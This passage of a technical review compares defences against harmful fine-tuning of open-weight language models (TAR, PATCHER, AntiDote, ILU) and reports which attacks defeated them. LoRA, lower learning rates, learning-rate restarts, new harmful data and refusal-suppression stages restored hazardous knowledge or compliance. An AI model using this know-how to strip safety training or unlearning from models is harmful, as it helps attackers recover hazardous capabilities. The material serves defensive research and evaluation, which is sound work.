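4. Add the gradient of the retain loss at the current weights, and take one step on the original model.

Step 2 saves a lot of computation. If the defender measures the loss at every fourth step, for example, one simulated attack serves as 16 attacks of different lengths, though these are not independent. But a full run of 750 rounds still simulates 48,000 steps of fine-tuning, almost a hundred times as many as a 500-step attacker takes, and it needed eight A100 GPUs.

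The gradient in step 2 should be a hypergradient, but differentiating through 64 steps of training on a model of this size may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore write the attacked weights as the starting weights plus a change:

attack(θ) = θ + Δ(θ)

Tamirisa and colleagues then treat Δ as a constant, although it depends on θ. They call this a straight-through estimate, but it is the same as the first-order approximation. Its error may be small at low learning rates, though they did not compare it with an exact hypergradient.

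The retain loss also has two parts:

L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²

L_LM is the usual next-token prediction loss on a harmless text x. The second part compares the hidden states h with those of the model at the end of the first stage, whose weights are θ₀, so it penalises changes inside the model even if the output stays the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues trained a biosecurity model without this part, and it scored 49.6% on MMLU, compared with 54.9% for the model trained with it.

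The same version also tests each stage separately. With only the first stage, the WMDP biosecurity score was 27.3% before the attacks and 59.4% after. With only the second stage, it was 47.3% before and 46.9% after, so that stage alone made the model hard to change but left much of the knowledge in place. With both stages, the score was 24.0% before and 31.3% after. These figures predate the correction to the test attacks, so the exact values are less reliable than the pattern.

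### Why the outer loop maximises entropy

MLAC's outer loop raises the attacker's own loss. For a language model, this loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this first, but training could diverge because cross-entropy has no upper limit. When they capped the loss to prevent this, the model learned to raise the attacker's loss sharply in the first few steps of an attack, after which the loss fell and stayed low.

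They replaced it with the entropy of the model's predictions on hazardous text:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, at about 11.76 for Llama-3's 128,256 tokens. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

An example with a four-word vocabulary shows how the two losses differ. Suppose one model gives a wrong word a probability of 0.997 and each of the other three words, including the right one, 0.001, while a second model gives all four words 0.25. The first model's cross-entropy is 6.9 and the second's is 1.39, so a defender who maximises cross-entropy would prefer the first. A defender who maximises entropy would prefer the second, because its entropy is 1.39, against only 0.02 for the first.

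This may explain the quick recovery. A model that is confidently wrong can still hold the knowledge needed to be right, as experiments with MLAC showed on tasks with only two possible answers. Uniform predictions give no sign of that knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the effect on the attacker's loss but don't give this explanation. They say they aimed to keep that loss high throughout fine-tuning, not only at the start.

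Entropy works better than cross-entropy in the outer loop, but it gives little protection without an inner loop. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama-3 with the capped cross-entropy, the model's biosecurity score after the attacks was 50.6%, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and its MMLU score was also lower. They also trained a model to have high entropy on hazardous text without simulating any attacks. Its biosecurity score rose from 33.2% to 65.8% under attack.

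### What was in the pool

For biosecurity, the pool held only six attacks, which combined three data recipes with two learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. The first recipe was text on cell biology from the Pile, a large public text collection. The second was a set of synthetic texts on biology called Camel AI. The third began with harmless text and switched to the Pile's cell biology text at a random point, on average two thirds of the way through.

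For chemical security and cybersecurity, the recipes were hazardous text, harmless text, and harmless text followed by hazardous text. The chemistry data are private, and the cybersecurity data are write-ups of hacking competitions. All the simulated attacks otherwise had the same settings: full-parameter fine-tuning, the AdamW optimiser, 64 steps, a batch size of 64, and no gradual warm-up of the learning rate. ResAlign's later pool also varied the fine-tuning method, the optimiser and the number of steps.

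Tamirisa and colleagues tested 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects, running each attack three times with different random seeds. Every attack lasted 500 steps, a length not used in training. Only two attacks, both in biosecurity, used new data, which came from a separate collection of hazardous biology texts. The researchers could not find a second collection of equal quality for the other subjects.

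### Average results and their cost

The table gives WMDP scores in per cent, averaged over all attacks. LLMU, which raises the model's loss on hazardous text without simulating an attacker, had the lowest average of the ordinary unlearning methods compared.

| Subject | Undefended | LLMU, before / after attacks | TAR, before / after attacks | MMLU, undefended / TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 29.9 / 61.3 | 28.1 / 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
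| Chemical security | 47.8 | 30.1 / 44.3 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 27.6 / 41.3 | 23.6 / 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

LLMU and TAR were about equally safe before the attacks, which removed most of LLMU's protection but left most of TAR's intact. However, TAR lowered the MMLU score by 10.6 points on average, compared with less than two for LLMU. For biosecurity, TAR's loss was 12.6 points, or about 30% of the amount by which the undefended model beat guessing. Few developers would accept that loss in a general-purpose model.

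The weight λ_TR controls this trade-off. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised it from 1 to 4 for biosecurity, the average score after the attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%, while MMLU fell from 62.5% to 54.7%. The last few points of protection therefore came with the largest loss of MMLU per point. A developer might reasonably prefer the lower setting, which still did far better than LLMU.

### Which attacks TAR resisted

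The results vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the next table gives two WMDP scores. These are the scores after attacks with learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, except in the row for the lower learning rate, where they are the scores without and with a warm-up. The second column lists what was new about each attack besides its length.

| Test attack | New | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
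|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text from the pool's sources | – | 25 / 25 | 25 / 23 | 28 / 25 |
| Harmless biology text only | Data mixture | 24 / 24 | 31 / 24 | 30 / 31 |
| Hazardous text, then harmless text | Order | 30 / 28 | 38 / 23 | 27 / 28 |
| Hazardous text from another source | Data | 24 / 24 | – | – |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | Optimiser | 25 / 28 | 24 / 25 | 32 / 24 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | Optimiser | 24 / 25 | 24 / 23 | 26 / 24 |
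| Adadelta | Optimiser | 43 / 44 | 29 / 30 | 24 / 28 |
| Batch size 32 | Setting | 25 / 28 | 28 / 23 | 28 / 24 |
| Batch size 128 | Setting | 26 / 24 | 24 / 23 | 26 / 24 |
| Warm-up of the learning rate | Setting | 25 / 25 | 25 / 23 | 29 / 25 |
| Learning rate with restarts | Setting | 53 / 52 | 25 / 25 | 33 / 36 |
| Learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Setting | 60 / 61 | 27 / 30 | 25 / 26 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Method | 68 / 62 | 38 / 32 | 36 / 34 |

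On biosecurity, 18 of the 26 attacks left the score at 30% or below, and the other eight raised it to 43% or more. The average of 35.2% falls between these two groups, so it reflects how many attacks of each kind were in the test more than what a typical attacker would achieve.

TAR resisted fine-tuning on new data. Training on the separate collection of hazardous biology texts left the score at 24%, as low as after any other attack on biosecurity. This agrees with ResAlign's good results on DreamBench++, although these two attacks kept the pool's optimiser, method and learning rates. TAR also resisted two of the three new optimisers and both new batch sizes. SGD was strong enough to do damage, since it raised the biosecurity score to 70% on a model treated with RMU, another ordinary unlearning method.

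The model's resistance also lasted beyond the length of the simulated attacks. In one biosecurity run with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, its predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, more than three times as long as any simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues compared models trained against 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps and found that longer simulations kept the attacker's loss high for longer. This is a reason to simulate attacks that are as long as the defender's compute allows.

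TAR failed worst against LoRA fine-tuning, which restored the biosecurity score to 68% at the lower of the two learning rates, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. On chemical security and cybersecurity, LoRA recovered at most about half of the undefended model's margin over guessing. TAR's training attacks were all full-parameter, and ResAlign showed the same weakness when Li and colleagues trained it without LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues used the same two learning rates for LoRA as for full-parameter fine-tuning, so an attacker who searched for a rate suited to LoRA might have recovered more.

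An attack with a lower learning rate did almost as much damage on biosecurity. This failure is more worrying than one that needs an unusual optimiser, because attackers usually try several learning rates. AdamW changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. By that estimate, a simulated attack at 2 × 10⁻⁵ could move a weight by about 0.0013 in 64 steps, and the successful attack, with steps a tenth the size, could move it by about 0.001 in 500. The successful attack therefore did not have to move the weights further than the simulated ones could.

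TAR may thus protect the biosecurity model partly by making training with large steps fail. The success of the attack with restarts is consistent with this explanation, since that attack repeatedly lowers the learning rate towards zero before raising it again. But the models for chemical security and cybersecurity resisted the attack with the lower learning rate, even though their pools did not contain it either. That attack was not simply too weak, because it restored most of the lost knowledge to the RMU models for those subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues do not explain why only the biosecurity model was so sensitive to the learning rate.

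On biosecurity, a single LoRA attack would recover nearly all of the measured knowledge, so TAR failed there by the worst-case standard. The worst scores on chemical security and cybersecurity were 38% and 36%, a real improvement within this set of attacks and this budget.

### How unseen were the test attacks?

Tamirisa and colleagues settled on many of the test attacks early in the project but later added others that they found broke intermediate versions of TAR. One such attack trains on hazardous text for the first 40% of its steps and on harmless text for the rest. In response, they added a related attack to the training pool that starts with harmless text instead. The biosecurity score after the test attack then fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

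That test attack is unseen only in a narrow sense. Tamirisa and colleagues designed the simulated version with the test attack in mind, though it was shorter and had the opposite order. More generally, a developer who keeps changing a defence until it passes a set of attacks will get better results on that set than on new attacks of equal strength. TAR's results on the 26 attacks therefore probably overstate how well it resists new ones. Its failures are stronger evidence than its successes, since nobody tuned TAR to fail. However, adding attacks because they worked makes the set harder than a random selection, which counts in TAR's favour.

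The change to the pool also provides some evidence of transfer. The average over all 26 attacks fell by 9.7 points, from 44.9% to 35.2%. Two were of the kind Tamirisa and colleagues were trying to block, but the average over the other 24 still fell by about eight points, so simulating one more data recipe helped against attacks that did not use it. The comparison uses only two trained models, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gain.

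Tamirisa and colleagues take the result as a sign that future work could easily fix the weakness against LoRA and unusual learning rates by adding those to the pool too. This is plausible for attacks the defender knows about. But the researchers did not try it, and each addition spreads the same number of simulation rounds over more attacks. Once the developer releases the weights, an attacker can also look for remaining gaps, and the developer can no longer patch them.

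The test also accidentally overlapped with training. The earlier version of the paper reported 28 test attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps, and claimed resistance to thousands of steps. Outside researchers then found that the results at 1,000 steps changed when they shuffled the attacker's data differently. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software library that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented data in orders already used in TAR's training.

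After fixing this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with the examples in five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for 500 steps in every run but varied a good deal after that. Few people would think to vary the order of the examples, but doing so led the revised paper to claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

They corrected a second error at the same time. The harmless conversations in the retain data contained a significant amount of hazardous material, so prompts could draw out the hazardous knowledge without any fine-tuning. They cleaned the data and trained new models, which did not have this weakness.

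### What an attacked model can still do

A capable model that lacks only the hazardous knowledge and a broken model that picks answers more or less at random both score low on WMDP, so a low score after an attack is not enough to tell which one the attacker has. Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever TAR kept the WMDP score low, the model's general ability after the attack was low too. In their preliminary experiments, general ability stayed high for many of the other methods. So TAR seems to work at least partly by breaking the model when someone trains it on hazardous text, which was also the second aim of Meta-Unlearning.

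They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. That is fair for the defender's purpose, but they also point out that an honest user whose data happen to include some hazardous text could end up with a poor model. A biology company that fine-tunes on its own research papers might have this problem without knowing why.

The models learned a harmless, unrelated subject with little or no rise in their WMDP scores. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the biosecurity model on economics texts, its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical-security model gained 4.2 points in economics, and its WMDP score fell slightly. They used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Hazardous text had undone the biosecurity protection at the same rate, so the outcome at that rate depended on the data.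 However, they tested only one harmless subject, and economics is very different from biology.

### Refusing harmful requests

For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues kept the two loops but changed the losses. The simulated attacker trains the model for 64 steps, at one of three learning rates, on the less acceptable answers in a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. The outer loop uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of answers. This loss is low when the attacked model favours a refusal over the harmful answer by more than the original model does. Training took only 100 rounds, followed by 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning to restore some general ability.

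Each of the five test attacks fine-tuned the resulting model for ten epochs on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. The dataset was new, and the attacks varied the learning rate, warm-up and batch size, but all five used full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW. None used LoRA, although it had done the most damage to the biosecurity model.

The attack success rate below comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, some written to get around refusals. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of ten. RR is a defence that redirects the model's internal response to harmful prompts.

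| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success rate before fine-tuning | Attack success rate after fine-tuning | MT-Bench before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| RR | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

After fine-tuning, TAR did best, but its advantage over the original model was under nine points, and the attacked model still complied with nearly two thirds of the requests. Before fine-tuning, the TAR model was less capable than the original and also less safe, complying more than twice as often. Tamirisa and colleagues say that safety before fine-tuning was not their priority, and they suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial defence such as RR.

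## PATCHER and AntiDote: stronger and learned training attacks

When an attack broke TAR, TAR's developers could add a similar attack to the training pool, but no list of attacks will ever be complete. Two later defences for language models, PATCHER and AntiDote, strengthen the simulated attack. PATCHER simulates longer fine-tuning than most earlier defences. AntiDote trains a second network to attack the model and keeps retraining that network as the model becomes more resistant.

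The reasoning comes from adversarial training, a standard way to make image classifiers resist slightly altered pictures. Applied to weights, it looks for the θ that solves

min over θ: max over δ in S: L(θ + δ)

Here δ is a change to the weights, S is the set of changes an attacker could make, and L is a loss that is low when the model is safe. A model that stays safe under the worst change in S also stays safe under every other change in S, whichever dataset, method or optimiser produced it. Training against one strong attack could therefore replace training against a long list of fine-tuning setups. This works only if the simulated attack is nearly as harmful as the worst change in S and S contains the changes real attackers will make.

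Vaccine and Booster, two earlier defences, simulate much weaker attacks. Vaccine trains the model to refuse while small disturbances shift its internal activations. Booster simulates one harmful training step and penalises the resulting fall in the harmful loss. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen defences, including these two, and argues that each protects only against a limited model of the attacker.

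### How PATCHER makes long attacks affordable

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, which alternates between two stages:

1. **Attack.** Copy the current model and fine-tune all of the copy's weights for 300 steps on harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Subtract the starting weights from the final ones. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
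2. **Defence.** Discard the copy, keep δ, and train the original model for 1,000 steps to make this sum small:

α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the ordinary next-token loss on safe answers to harmful questions. With α at 0.5, this loss counts equally before and after the attack. The sum has the same form as the harm terms in ResAlign's objective. Raising α steadily lowered the attack success rate, but at α = 1 the model sometimes gave incoherent answers, a problem similar to ResAlign's at the extreme.

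PATCHER saves computation by reusing the attack vector across updates. Over 15 rounds, it runs 4,500 steps of simulated fine-tuning and makes 15,000 updates to the defended model. TAR runs a new attack for every update, so the TAR model in the PATCHER paper's comparison took 16,000 simulated steps for 250 updates.

Reuse also makes the gradient less accurate. PATCHER already relies on the first-order approximation, as TAR does, and it also keeps the same δ while θ moves away from the weights at which the attack began. The researchers derived a bound on the relative error of the gradient when the attacker uses plain gradient descent with step size η. Without reuse, and leaving out smaller terms, the bound is

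η · [ M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ]

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks. M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The second part disappears when the simulated attack is as long as the real one, which is the theoretical argument for longer simulations. The first part comes from the first-order approximation, and longer simulations do not reduce it.

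A relative error below 1 means that a small enough update still reduces the loss. In PATCHER's main test, η is 10⁻⁵ and the attack lasts 2,000 steps, so the first part alone is 0.02 · M₋. The bound therefore guarantees nothing once M₋ exceeds 50. The proof also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one. It supports simulating longer attacks but gives no reason to expect protection against new data or methods.

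Reusing δ for k updates adds η² M₋ M₊ T k to the bound, where T is the length of the attack. This term, which the researchers call second-order, is the first-order error multiplied by η M₊ k. At k = 1,000 that factor is 0.01 · M₊, so the extra error is negligible only if M₊ is well below 100. In their experiments, increasing k from 200 to 500 changed little, but increasing it to 1,000 raised the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 11.0% to 18.2%. The main results use k = 1,000, so a smaller k would probably improve them.

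PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attack ran for 50 steps. Protection improved quickly as the researchers increased the number to 300, then levelled off, although the test attacks were much longer. This is the best evidence that stronger simulated attacks help, because only the length changed. The researchers suggest that beyond 300 steps, the difference between the simulated and real attackers' data matters more than attack length. If so, further gains would have to come from more varied data.

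### Results against SFT, Vaccine, Booster and TAR

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that the researchers had first trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They applied each defence and then fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful pairs from BeaverTails and 800 maths problems. The baseline, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used the same safe answers as PATCHER but did not simulate an attack. Qwen3-Max, another language model, judged the answers to three sets of harmful requests.

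Averaged over the three sets, the attack success rate was 20.9% for PATCHER, 51.1% for SFT, 54.9% for Booster, 64.3% for Vaccine and 88.1% for TAR. PATCHER also had a lower rate than SFT on two larger models, with 28.2% against 54.4% on Qwen3-4B and 46.0% against 76.8% on Llama-3-8B.

TAR's result is probably not a fair measure of the method. The researchers used 250 TAR updates on a model that had not learned to refuse, compared with 15,000 updates for SFT, so the TAR model may have had too little ordinary safety training. On Llama-3-8B, they ran out of memory, so they tested TAR's officially released model instead. It scored 73.9%, slightly better than SFT.

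The size of PATCHER's lead also depends on the judge. Under four other judge models, SFT's average was between 13.5% and 21.6% and PATCHER's between 10.2% and 16.9%. PATCHER had the lowest average under every judge, but its lead over SFT shrank from 30 points to between three and six. A student who labelled 650 responses found 137 harmful, and Qwen3-Max flagged 139. Only 108 responses were in both groups, and the similar totals do not rule out that Qwen3-Max flags one defence's answers more readily than another's.

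### How PATCHER's protection changed in unseen setups

PATCHER trained only against full-parameter fine-tuning with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so LoRA was a method unseen during training, and any higher learning rate was an unseen setting. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent. Unless noted, the test attack is the same as in the main comparison.

| Test attack | New | SFT | PATCHER | Reduction |
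|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Length and data mixture | 51.1 | 20.9 | 59% |
| Harmful pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmful data | 55.6 | 34.6 | 38% |
| Harmful pairs from Toxic-DPO | Harmful data | 57.5 | 48.1 | 16% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) instead of maths | Harmless data | 48.8 | 42.8 | 12% |
| Harmless data first, then harmful | Order | 44.5 | 30.8 | 31% |
| Learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Setting | 79.9 | 64.4 | 19% |
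| RMSProp | Optimiser | 55.7 | 44.9 | 19% |
| DPO (β = 0.1), then ordinary fine-tuning | Loss | 46.8 | 44.6 | 5% |
| LoRA, rank 32, at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Method and setting | 67.5 | 61.0 | 10% |
| LoRA, rank 128, at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Method and setting | 73.9 | 63.3 | 14% |

PATCHER did better than SFT in every row, but its advantage shrank with every further change to the attack. The researchers give no error margins after the third row, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. PATCHER lost some protection on new harmful data, even when the source was similar. It kept more of its advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which were compiled by some of the same people, than on Toxic-DPO.

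PATCHER kept about half of its relative advantage when the attacker trained on harmless data before harmful data. TAR scored 87.7% on that test, nearly the same as in the main comparison, so the order of the data alone doesn't explain TAR's result.

The gap under LoRA is small partly because of the learning rate. At 10⁻⁵, rank-32 LoRA did almost no damage even to the SFT model, whose attack success rate was 1.3%, so that test could not show much about the defence. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, LoRA did serious damage, but full-parameter fine-tuning at that rate had already reduced PATCHER's advantage from 59% to 19%. Switching to LoRA seems to have reduced it a little further. Booster scored 62.7% against rank-32 LoRA, about as well as PATCHER. The LoRA tests did not include TAR.

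A higher learning rate may be so effective because it lets an attack move the weights further than the simulated attacks do in training. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps, as for TAR's attacks, gives an estimate of how far a weight could move. This is about 0.003 for a simulated attack, 0.02 for the main test attack, and 0.1 for the same test attack at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, more than thirty times as far as in training. PATCHER trains the model to be safe at θ and at θ + δ, which does not ensure safety much further away.

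Some attacks with new losses left PATCHER no safer than SFT. In one test, the attacker first trained the model for 200 steps to make its own refusals less likely, then fine-tuned it as usual. The attack success rate was 28.1% for PATCHER and 21.3% for SFT. With a first stage of 500 steps, PATCHER was again safer, at 29.9% against 36.5% for SFT.

PATCHER suggests simulating attackers with different learning rates, optimisers and losses to address these weaknesses. The paper starts by arguing for stronger attacks, but its results led back to a more varied pool of attackers.

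They also found that a PATCHER model might learn less from LoRA fine-tuning. It solved 16.6% of maths problems in a standard test after rank-32 LoRA at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 29.6% after full-parameter fine-tuning. They suggest that a model trained to resist weight changes may also resist harmless low-rank training. But the SFT model, which had no such training, reached only 16.0% with LoRA, so the low score may have more to do with LoRA at that learning rate than with PATCHER.

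### AntiDote's learned attacker

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025), in *AntiDote*, replaced simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. Sanyal and colleagues presented the method at the AAAI conference in 2026. The hypernetwork produces an attack in three steps:

1. The defended model reads a harmful prompt, and the hypernetwork receives the activations that one of the model's layers computes for it.
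2. The hypernetwork compares these activations with one another through self-attention and combines them into a single summary.
3. From the summary it produces two small matrices, U and V. Their product VU is a LoRA addition, or patch, for that layer.

Layers come in different shapes, so the hypernetwork has separate input and output parts for each shape and shares the rest. Its aim is to make the patched model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. Let d be the log-probability of the safe answer minus that of the harmful answer. The defender's safety loss is then

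−log σ(d), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If d is 5, the loss is about 0.007. If the patch lowers d to −2, the loss rises to about 2.1.

The hypernetwork and the defender alternate, each training for k steps while the other's weights stay fixed. The hypernetwork learns to lower d, while the defender learns to raise d in the patched model. The defender trains its own LoRA addition, which the developer merges into the model at the end.

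During its turn, the defender also trains on general instructions with the patch removed, to preserve the model's usefulness. When Sanyal and colleagues left the patch in place during this training, accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about five points.

This design avoids the first-order approximation because the defender can differentiate through the hypernetwork exactly. But the gradient describes how the hypernetwork's patch would respond to a change in the defended model, and real fine-tuning may respond differently. PATCHER uses actual fine-tuning as its attack but only roughly approximates the gradient.

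It is also unclear whether the hypernetwork is a stronger attacker than a real user. It can generate a new patch for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning must produce one set of weights that works for all of them. But the hypernetwork can only make low-rank changes, and it produces each patch in a single pass.

### Does the attacker need to adapt?

Sanyal and colleagues tested a version in which the hypernetwork received a fixed representation of the prompt and could not read the defended model's activations. The harmful score, the percentage of outputs that a classifier judged unsafe, rose from 5.7 to 33.1 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 9.9 to 34.8 on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama score was about as bad as the 33.7 for SFT.

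AntiDote concludes that the attacker must adapt to the defender, because an attack based only on the prompt goes out of date as the model changes. The experiment shows only that access to the activations helped a great deal. By the paper's description, the limited version differed only in its input, so its hypernetwork still trained against the current defender every k steps. A test of continual adaptation would stop training the hypernetwork partway through and compare the resulting models.

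### What AntiDote's tests cover

In the main test, Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned ten models of up to 27 billion parameters on data that was 20% harmful. The average harmful score was 7.4 for AntiDote, 9.6 for Booster, 29.0 for TAR, 32.2 for Vaccine and 38.6 for SFT. AntiDote's 2.2-point lead over Booster is smaller than two inconsistencies in its reported scores. Its score for Llama-3.2-3B is 5.3 in one place and 8.5 in another, with no explanation. For Qwen-2.5-7B, its score is 6.9 in the main comparison and 20.1 in a separate test with the same share of harmful data.

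Sanyal and colleagues do not state whether these attacks used LoRA or full-parameter fine-tuning, which matters because AntiDote trained only against low-rank patches. They may have used LoRA, since Booster did far better than SFT under these attacks but slightly worse than SFT in PATCHER's full-parameter test. However, the two groups also used different models, data and judges, which could also explain the difference.

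The clearest tests outside LoRA involved no fine-tuning. Sanyal and colleagues report results for 52 attacks, which they say include direct attacks on the weights. Their appendix lists 50, all of which are either kinds of harmful request or ways of wording or disguising a prompt, such as role-play, encoded text and automatically optimised suffixes. AntiDote had a low harmful score on most of them, though Booster and TAR did slightly better on a few, such as requests buried among harmless instructions.

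Resistance to prompt attacks is weak evidence of resistance to a new fine-tuning method. PATCHER reduced the success rate of GCG, a well-known prompt attack, from 53.5% to 15.0%, but that of rank-32 LoRA only from 67.5% to 61.0%. AntiDote's results therefore do not establish how well it resists full-parameter fine-tuning.

### Comparison with a fixed pool

The three approaches use computation differently. The training times below are relative to SFT on the same model. They come from two groups with different hardware and settings, so small differences mean little.

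| | TAR's fixed pool | PATCHER | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | Full-parameter runs with several data recipes and learning rates | Long full-parameter runs with one dataset and one learning rate | LoRA patches from a trained network |
| What changes during training | The sampled setup and the model | The sampled examples and the model | The prompt, the model and the attacker |
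| Simulated fine-tuning steps per update | 64 | 0.3 | None |
| Training time | 2.5 times SFT (1.5 billion weights) | 2.25 times SFT (1.5 billion weights) | 3.3 times SFT (3 billion weights) |

PATCHER's reuse saved less time than would be expected from the step counts, because PATCHER made 60 times as many updates as TAR. PATCHER used 44 GB of memory, compared with TAR's 71 GB. A parallel version, which runs the attacks on a separate GPU, cut PATCHER's time to 1.55 times that of SFT but needed 91 GB in total. In Sanyal and colleagues' measurements, TAR took 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as AntiDote, depending on the model. AntiDote's training time relative to SFT rose with model size, to about six times as long at 12 billion weights.

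A pool can cover any setup the defender thinks to include, but the model may overfit to those setups. For example, Tamirisa and colleagues' biosecurity model failed at a learning rate below those in its pool. PATCHER can overfit to how far and in what direction one recipe moves the weights, and its losses at higher learning rates and on new data are consistent with this explanation.

AntiDote could overfit to its own attacker, the hypernetwork. The patch depends on the model's activations, so the defender can lower its loss by changing the activations until the hypernetwork produces a weak patch. Even then, ordinary fine-tuning might still undo the model's safety training. Retraining the hypernetwork should limit the problem, but only tests with several real fine-tuning methods would show whether it does.

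A developer could also combine strength and variety. PATCHER runs only 15 attacks, so each could use a different dataset, optimiser, learning rate or method with almost no extra compute. But with so few rounds, the model would train against each kind of attack only once or twice, and later training might undo what it learned from earlier attacks.

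## ILU and BECON: seeking transfer without a diverse pool

A defender may not need more or stronger simulated attacks if the released weights have a property that protects them against fine-tuning in general. ILU and BECON, two defences for language models, are attempts to train for such a property directly. ILU is meant to limit the influence of a user's harmless data on the model, and BECON is meant to slow harmful training.

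### ILU: a penalty in place of simulated users

ILU is based on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. Suppose a developer trains a model to recognise an illness in X-rays from several hospitals. The model may learn to rely on marks that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images, which help at that hospital but mislead elsewhere. IRM trains the model to use internal features for which the same final predictor works best at every hospital.

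Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, treat fine-tuning datasets the way IRM treats hospitals. Solving IRM exactly would mean differentiating through an optimum, which is as awkward as computing a hypergradient. They therefore use a common simplification, which multiplies the model's output scores f by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the fine-tuning loss for being sensitive to w. Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) minimises

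L_unlearn(θ) + λ · Σᵢ [ dLᵢ(w · f)/dw at w = 1 ]²

L_unlearn is an ordinary unlearning objective with harm and utility terms, Lᵢ is the loss on fine-tuning dataset i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that a user's training moves the weights along the gradient of the user's loss, so if that gradient were zero, the weights would not change and the forgotten knowledge would stay forgotten. ILU needs no inner loop because the penalty depends only on the current weights.

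However, a zero derivative with respect to w does not make the gradient with respect to the weights zero. For example, a model might choose between two answers, always with 88% confidence, and be right 88% of the time. Scaling its scores up would make it overconfident and scaling them down would make it underconfident, so the derivative is zero. A user could still change its weights by training it to be right more often.

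After fine-tuning, models with ILU averaged 82.3% on the users' tasks, almost the same as the 82.4% for models without it. The ILU models' weights must have changed during fine-tuning, so ILU's protection cannot come from keeping them fixed.

### One training dataset against three

Wang and colleagues tested ILU mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model with seven billion weights, from which they removed the biosecurity knowledge that WMDP measures. They added ILU to two existing unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO). RMU pushes the model's internal response to hazardous text towards random values, while NPO treats hazardous text as an example of what not to write.

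One version of ILU computed its penalty only on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. Another used GSM8K, AGNews and WinoGrande together. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on six harmless datasets, one at a time, until its accuracy on the task stopped improving.

The table gives WMDP biosecurity scores in per cent, where lower is safer and guessing scores 25%. Each score after fine-tuning is an average over three points in the run. The original model scored 64% before fine-tuning and about 63% afterwards.

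| Fine-tuning data | Used to train ILU | RMU | RMU + ILU, three datasets | RMU + ILU, one dataset | NPO | NPO + ILU, three datasets | NPO + ILU, one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32 | 33 | 32 | 48 | 47 | 44 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Both versions | 59 | 37 | 36 | 53 | 47 | 43 |
| AGNews (news topics) | Three-dataset version | 58 | 37 | 33 | 52 | 48 | 43 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | Three-dataset version | 58 | 38 | 33 | 52 | 47 | 42 |
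| SST-2 (film reviews) | Neither | 58 | 35 | 38 | 53 | 49 | 41 |
| MNLI (inference) | Neither | 59 | 34 | 35 | 55 | 49 | 48 |
| QQP (paraphrases) | Neither | 59 | 36 | 34 | 53 | 48 | 42 |

Harmless fine-tuning undid most of what RMU had achieved but barely changed the model that also used one-dataset ILU. The ILU model's average score was 35%, compared with 58% for RMU alone. Wang and colleagues call this 23-percentage-point difference a 23% improvement. The gain for NPO was about nine points, four of which existed before fine-tuning.

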